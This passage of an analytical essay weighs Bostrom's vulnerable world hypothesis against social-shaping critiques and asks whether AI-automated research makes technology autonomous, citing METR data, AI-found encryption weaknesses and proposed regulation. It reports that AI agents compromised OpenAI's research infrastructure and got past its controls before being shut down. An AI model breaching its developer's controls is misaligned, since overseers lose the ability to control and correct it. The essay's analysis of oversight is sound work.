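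Other circumstances may matter more than totalitarianism. Torres, drawing on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, argues that apocalyptic movements grow when people feel their identity is under threat and see no ordinary way out. Torres expects climate change to make these conditions more common, and cites research linking a severe drought to Syria's civil war, in which the Islamic State gained strength. Other scholars dispute how much the drought contributed.

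Rates of ordinary violence vary with society. Japan's murder rate is less than a tenth of America's, and a tenfold difference in the residual would matter on Bostrom's own assumptions. But Japan also produced Aum, so a society that is very good at preventing murder may not be as good at preventing apocalyptic violence. Nobody has shown how to reduce the residual tenfold. Ćirković hopes that people radicalized by oppression will be easier to win back because they began with a moral objection to it, but he acknowledges that this needs more research.

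### When one person is enough

Bostrom's strong reply is that some technologies might be so easy to use and so destructive that a single person anywhere could devastate civilization. Better schools, fairer governments and deradicalization programmes would then have to reduce the number of people who would use them to zero, and no society has come close to eliminating any serious crime. Differences between societies would hardly matter, because one person in the worst-run country could decide the outcome for everyone. This is the case in which the hypothesis comes closest to technological determinism.

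The reply covers only part of the danger. If destructiveness is spread evenly, as Bostrom supposes, one attacker is enough in about one case in five. The other cases require several attackers, sometimes more than a thousand, so the number of willing people matters. Ćirković suspects that even Type-1 attacks would usually require some minimum number of people working together. The apocalyptic residual is also not essential to the other types of vulnerability, which arise from ordinary motives or from accidents.

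Still, a single weapon of this kind could make the hypothesis true if continued research eventually gave everyone access to it. A critic who relies on the social causes of violence therefore has to argue that people will never develop such a weapon, or that they will have a defence against it when they do.

Removing every malicious person might not be enough. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that if 500 people each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of ending civilization by mistake, it would almost certainly end within ten years. Bostrom's definition of a Type 1 vulnerability leaves out such accidents because it mentions only the apocalyptic residual. Changing people's motives would do little to prevent accidents, whereas limiting access to the technology would protect against both malice and carelessness.

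## Whether AI-driven research makes technology autonomous

When Winner described people losing direction of technology, they still did all the inventing themselves. By late 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, were doing a large share of the research at the companies that build them. Whether this makes technology autonomous in a more literal sense depends on which of three things has happened:

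- AI carries out steps of research, such as writing code and running experiments. In late 2026 this was routine at the leading AI companies.
- AI chooses the questions, by deciding what is worth studying and which results to pursue. People still made most of these decisions.
- People are unable to stop the research or turn it in another direction. Nobody had shown this, although a company that stopped alone risked falling behind its rivals.

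A laboratory could automate every experiment and still study only what its owners wanted. People can also lose control over where research goes even when they do all of it by hand, as in Winner's account of drift.

### Measurements of AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate of doubling, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in less than ten months.

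The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But people differ so much in how fast they work that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have almost as much trouble with tasks that take a person two minutes as with tasks that take thirty. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like a tenfold gain.

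Models also do best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and much real research has no such answers. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported on the work its own researchers give to agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

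Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do. One extrapolation implied that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. This is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data, which is about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because researchers' requests can be vague, depend on things nobody wrote down, or be impossible to carry out. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's 27 hours as how long a company can leave an agent to work alone.

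METR also examined AI research inside Anthropic. Its main conclusion, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so outsiders cannot properly check these findings. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn about research it might want to influence.

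### Who chooses the questions

According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person by mid-August. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of their output. People set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

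METR tested this kind of judgment by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments.

The division of labour may not last, because human judgment limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that choosing questions and judging results takes up 20 per cent of a project, and that AI does the remaining work ten times as fast as people did. The project would be about 3.6 times as fast overall, and only five times as fast even if AI did its part instantly. A company could escape this limit by letting AI make more of the decisions, and military-economic selection would favour companies that did so. Machines could come to direct science without anyone deciding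 that they should, because managers would only have to delegate slightly more each year.

AI can also influence which questions researchers pursue, even when people make all the choices. Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. Researchers with powerful AI help on such problems have a reason to prefer them to problems that are harder to check. Winner would have called this reverse adaptation, since people would be adjusting their goals to suit the means they had.

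Some forecasters expect AI to take over decisions about research very soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first forecast depends on nobody deliberately slowing development by much, so the group is predicting very fast progress without claiming that people cannot prevent it.

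Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that automated research need not lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. Better models can do more of the research that produces their successors, but each round of improvement may also be harder than the last. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration. If each round takes 10 per cent longer than the last, progress slows even though AI does all the work. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large speed-up. But such a shortage could still slow research later, so he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

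### Whether people can stop the research

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service where it trained agents, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on the model into more secure facilities.

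In these events, agents got past a company's controls, which is a reason to doubt that machines will stay where people put them. But people noticed and switched the systems off. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Its success in July is therefore weak evidence that it could stop later models.

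OpenAI's managers could choose which models to study, but a safety rule that stopped work on one project also did little to reduce the total amount of research. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI devoted to Astra-class models in the work it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the computing power devoted to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

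A company may also be able to stop but unwilling to, because its rivals would carry on. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Under mandatory rules, each company would lose less ground by slowing down, since its competitors would have to do the same. The obstacle is the coordination failure that Bostrom describes, and it would exist even if every AI model obeyed its owner perfectly.

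### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Banks, governments and websites protect messages with encryption, much of which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In early December 2026, the public learned that AI had found weaknesses in some of this mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent experts said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, but it and two other government offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of Bitcoin plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to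 judge how serious the danger was.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies said the weaknesses were part of the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". This fits the urn metaphor well, because no society chose these mathematical facts or could have negotiated them away. The two separate discoveries also suggest convergence. But the companies train similar models on much the same published mathematics, and both were looking for cryptographic weaknesses. They did not disclose whether they had found the same weaknesses, and outsiders do not know how many other laboratories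 looked and found nothing.

That number helps in estimating how long the secret will last. Suppose we start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. If two laboratories have tried and both succeeded, we would give a third a 75 per cent chance of success. If five have tried and only two succeeded, we would give a sixth a 3 in 7 chance, or about 43 per cent. In either case, if several other capable laboratories look, at least one will probably find the weaknesses.

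The companies made the same point. They said American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This resembles the familiar excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway, but the companies used it as a reason to speed up the defence, and they chose what to do next. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They could instead have published everything at once, or kept the weaknesses secret even from the people who needed to replace the encryption.

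The companies need to keep their secret only until people have replaced the vulnerable encryption, though Bostrom's story of easy nukes leads readers to expect that such a secret will leak. Both companies have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Suppose somebody else has a 30 per cent chance each year of finding the weaknesses. The chance that this happens before the switch is complete is about 76 per cent if the switch takes four years, but about 16 per cent if it takes six months.

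A short delay is useful only because a replacement already exists. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers in 2016 for methods that could withstand quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. Those standards rely on different mathematics, so they also provide a defence against AI mathematicians. This is a good example of differential technological development, although it was partly luck, since the programme's main purpose was to prepare for quantum computers. Monday's theoretical attack on the newer standards shows that this protection may not last.

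The two companies can replace only their own encryption, so hospitals, banks and foreign governments have to replace theirs themselves. Spies may also have recorded old messages in the hope of reading them later, and new standards cannot protect those. The weaknesses were not a black ball, since nobody expects them to kill a large part of humanity. The case supports the view that separate research efforts converge on the same discoveries while people still choose how to respond, but very few people made the choices here. Hobson and Corry's fear of a small security elite acting in humanity's name therefore applies, even if the decisions were good.

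### Claims that the course of AI is fixed

The most explicit case for inevitability is *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, a company that Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded that year. The essay argues that people discover technologies more than they design them, citing simultaneous inventions and the resemblance between Aztec and Spanish society when the two first met. It also argues that those who refuse a useful technology lose out to competitors who adopt it. It concludes that AI will eventually do all human work, and that people can decide only whether to help bring this about sooner.

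Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its stated aim is to automate all work, and it sells AI companies simulated tasks for training their models. This does not make the argument wrong, but the argument does not rule out delaying automation, which Mechanize has a commercial reason to oppose. Even if full automation were certain to come, people could have good reasons to wait, for instance until they had better safeguards or a fairer way to share the wealth. The Aztecs and the Spaniards resembled each other in broad capabilities that developed over thousands of years. That resemblance is of little use in predicting who will own AI systems in ten years or what the law will let them do.

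Claims like this are common in the industry but far from universal. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that influential AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The enthusiasts' dominant story combined utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress, and writers often acknowledged a risk only to introduce more technology as the solution. But the executives' views varied widely, and diverged further after ChatGPT's release. If MacKenzie is right that predicting progress helps bring it about, it matters that these predictions come from people who decide how much to spend on AI.

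In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will determine its own future. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from the adoption of those products by hospitals, courts and firms. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. In a guide to the essay later that year, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. Newsroom America reports that the weak results on open-ended tasks in METR's November tests did not surprise Kapoor.

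This view is compatible with fast research, because an invention can appear quickly and spread slowly. It fits the encryption case less well. A firm adopting AI needs its staff to retrain and reorganise their work, but someone exploiting a weakness in encryption doesn't need that kind of cooperation. Slow adoption instead holds back defenders, because thousands of organisations have to replace their systems before they are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker for technologies that a few people can use to do great harm than for those that have to spread widely before they have large effects.

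*Why do we need social singularity?* describes a different process, in which people respond to what they expect of AI as well as to what it does, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The paper uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, perhaps before such AI exists. It criticizes the scenarios it examines for including only feedback that makes matters worse. It also draws on the historian Alex Roland, who thinks that people exercise choice when they invent something and again when they put it to use.

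People did react in 2026, as predicted, but reactions do not always make the world safer. Someone who expects a rival to build superhuman AI may try to slow everybody down or to build it first, and a forecast that alarms voters may also attract investors. The criticism shows that a realistic scenario has to include politics, but politics may still not prevent the disaster.

### Chips, power, money and law

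AI research depends on physical things that governments can find and count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit on progress as other bottlenecks shrink. Automation could make research easier to restrain in one respect, because governments can ration the chips that AI researchers run on but not the thoughts of human scientists. Since OpenAI easily moved chips from one model to others, a limit on total computing power would probably slow research more than a ban on a particular model.

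Data centres also need electricity, water and building permits. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case. Capital B, a news organization, found that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes show that people can refuse a technology where they live, for reasons that have little to do with threats to civilization. They are weaker evidence that people can slow AI as a whole, because a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another.

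AI-driven research can continue only while investors or customers pay for it, so they could in principle insist on safety. By the time of OpenAI's November report, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. But investors also want their company to stay ahead of its competitors, which can discourage them from insisting on safety. Rules that made companies pay for the harm they cause would give investors a stronger reason to insist on it.

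Some of the pressure for new laws comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

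A fixed wait would matter more as research became faster. If a company needs 180 days to build each generation of models, a wait of 75 days slows it by about 29 per cent. If AI cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would slow the company by about 71 per cent. However fast the research became, the company could not complete five generations in a year. The effect would be smaller if researchers made progress with older models during the wait. Rivals not subject to the law would not have to wait, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

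Amodei opposes a general pause, and his company, Anthropic, could probably afford to comply with such rules more easily than a small competitor could. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Critics of inevitability claims should take that suspicion as seriously as Mechanize's interest in automation. The suspicion is a reason to examine each rule, since outside testing could protect the public even if it also benefited Anthropic.

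The measures already in force are much weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Caputo and colleagues report that after the encryption findings, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their commitments under the accord. The companies cooperated, but they had good reasons of their own, since they rely on the same encryption as everyone else. A harder test will come when a company can gain a large lead by breaking its promise.

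These levers are real enough to refute the claim that AI's course is already beyond human control. Mowshowitz, who expects disaster if development continues at this speed, still writes that the laboratories could stop or that others could stop them. Nothing in the record of 2026 settles whether enough people will agree to stop development in time.

### What automation changes for social shaping

Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis have argued partly that research is difficult and that an attacker would need accomplices, who might refuse or talk. Automation weakens this argument, although in trials AI has helped novices much more at a computer than at the laboratory bench. An attacker who used AI agents would also need fewer human accomplices. The agents might still refuse or alert someone, but only if the company that built them had designed them to, so this safeguard would depend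 on the decisions of a few firms rather than the consciences of many people.

Automation also shortens the time that institutions have to respond to a discovery. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and more than six years passed before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. If AI compresses such work into weeks, a government may learn of a danger only after it has become practical.

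The critics' points about ownership, deployment and law hold up better. Somebody owns the chips, pays for the electricity and decides which models to release. Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their findings on encryption because they controlled the unreleased models that had produced them. If anyone could download an equally capable model, withholding the findings would have achieved far less. This kind of control depends on only a few organizations having the most powerful AI, which gives them a great deal of power over everyone else. Scholars of social shaping study this kind of political problem, and automation makes it more pressing.

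AI also speeds up defence. The researchers who found the encryption weaknesses looked for them to give defenders time to act. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help secure critical infrastructure and make AI itself safer. But a defence protects people only once it reaches them. A company can send a software fix around the world in hours, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. The evidence that AI speeds up coordination between governments is much thinner. AI might help governments detect treaty violations or draft a treaty's terms, but they would still have to trust one another enough to sign it.

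This difference in speed affects the long-run danger. If people draw 100 balls a year from Bostrom's urn, each draw at first carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a black ball, and better institutions reduce the risk per draw by 5 per cent a year, then the yearly risks add up to about 0.2. That leaves about an 82 per cent chance of never drawing a black ball. If AI raises the number of draws to 1,000 a year while institutions improve only as fast as before, the risks add up to 2 and the chance falls to about 14 per cent. To bring it back to 82 per cent, people would have to halve the risk per draw every year. AI may help engineers repair software that quickly, but nobody has yet shown that it can help legislatures, inspectors and treaty negotiators work that fast.
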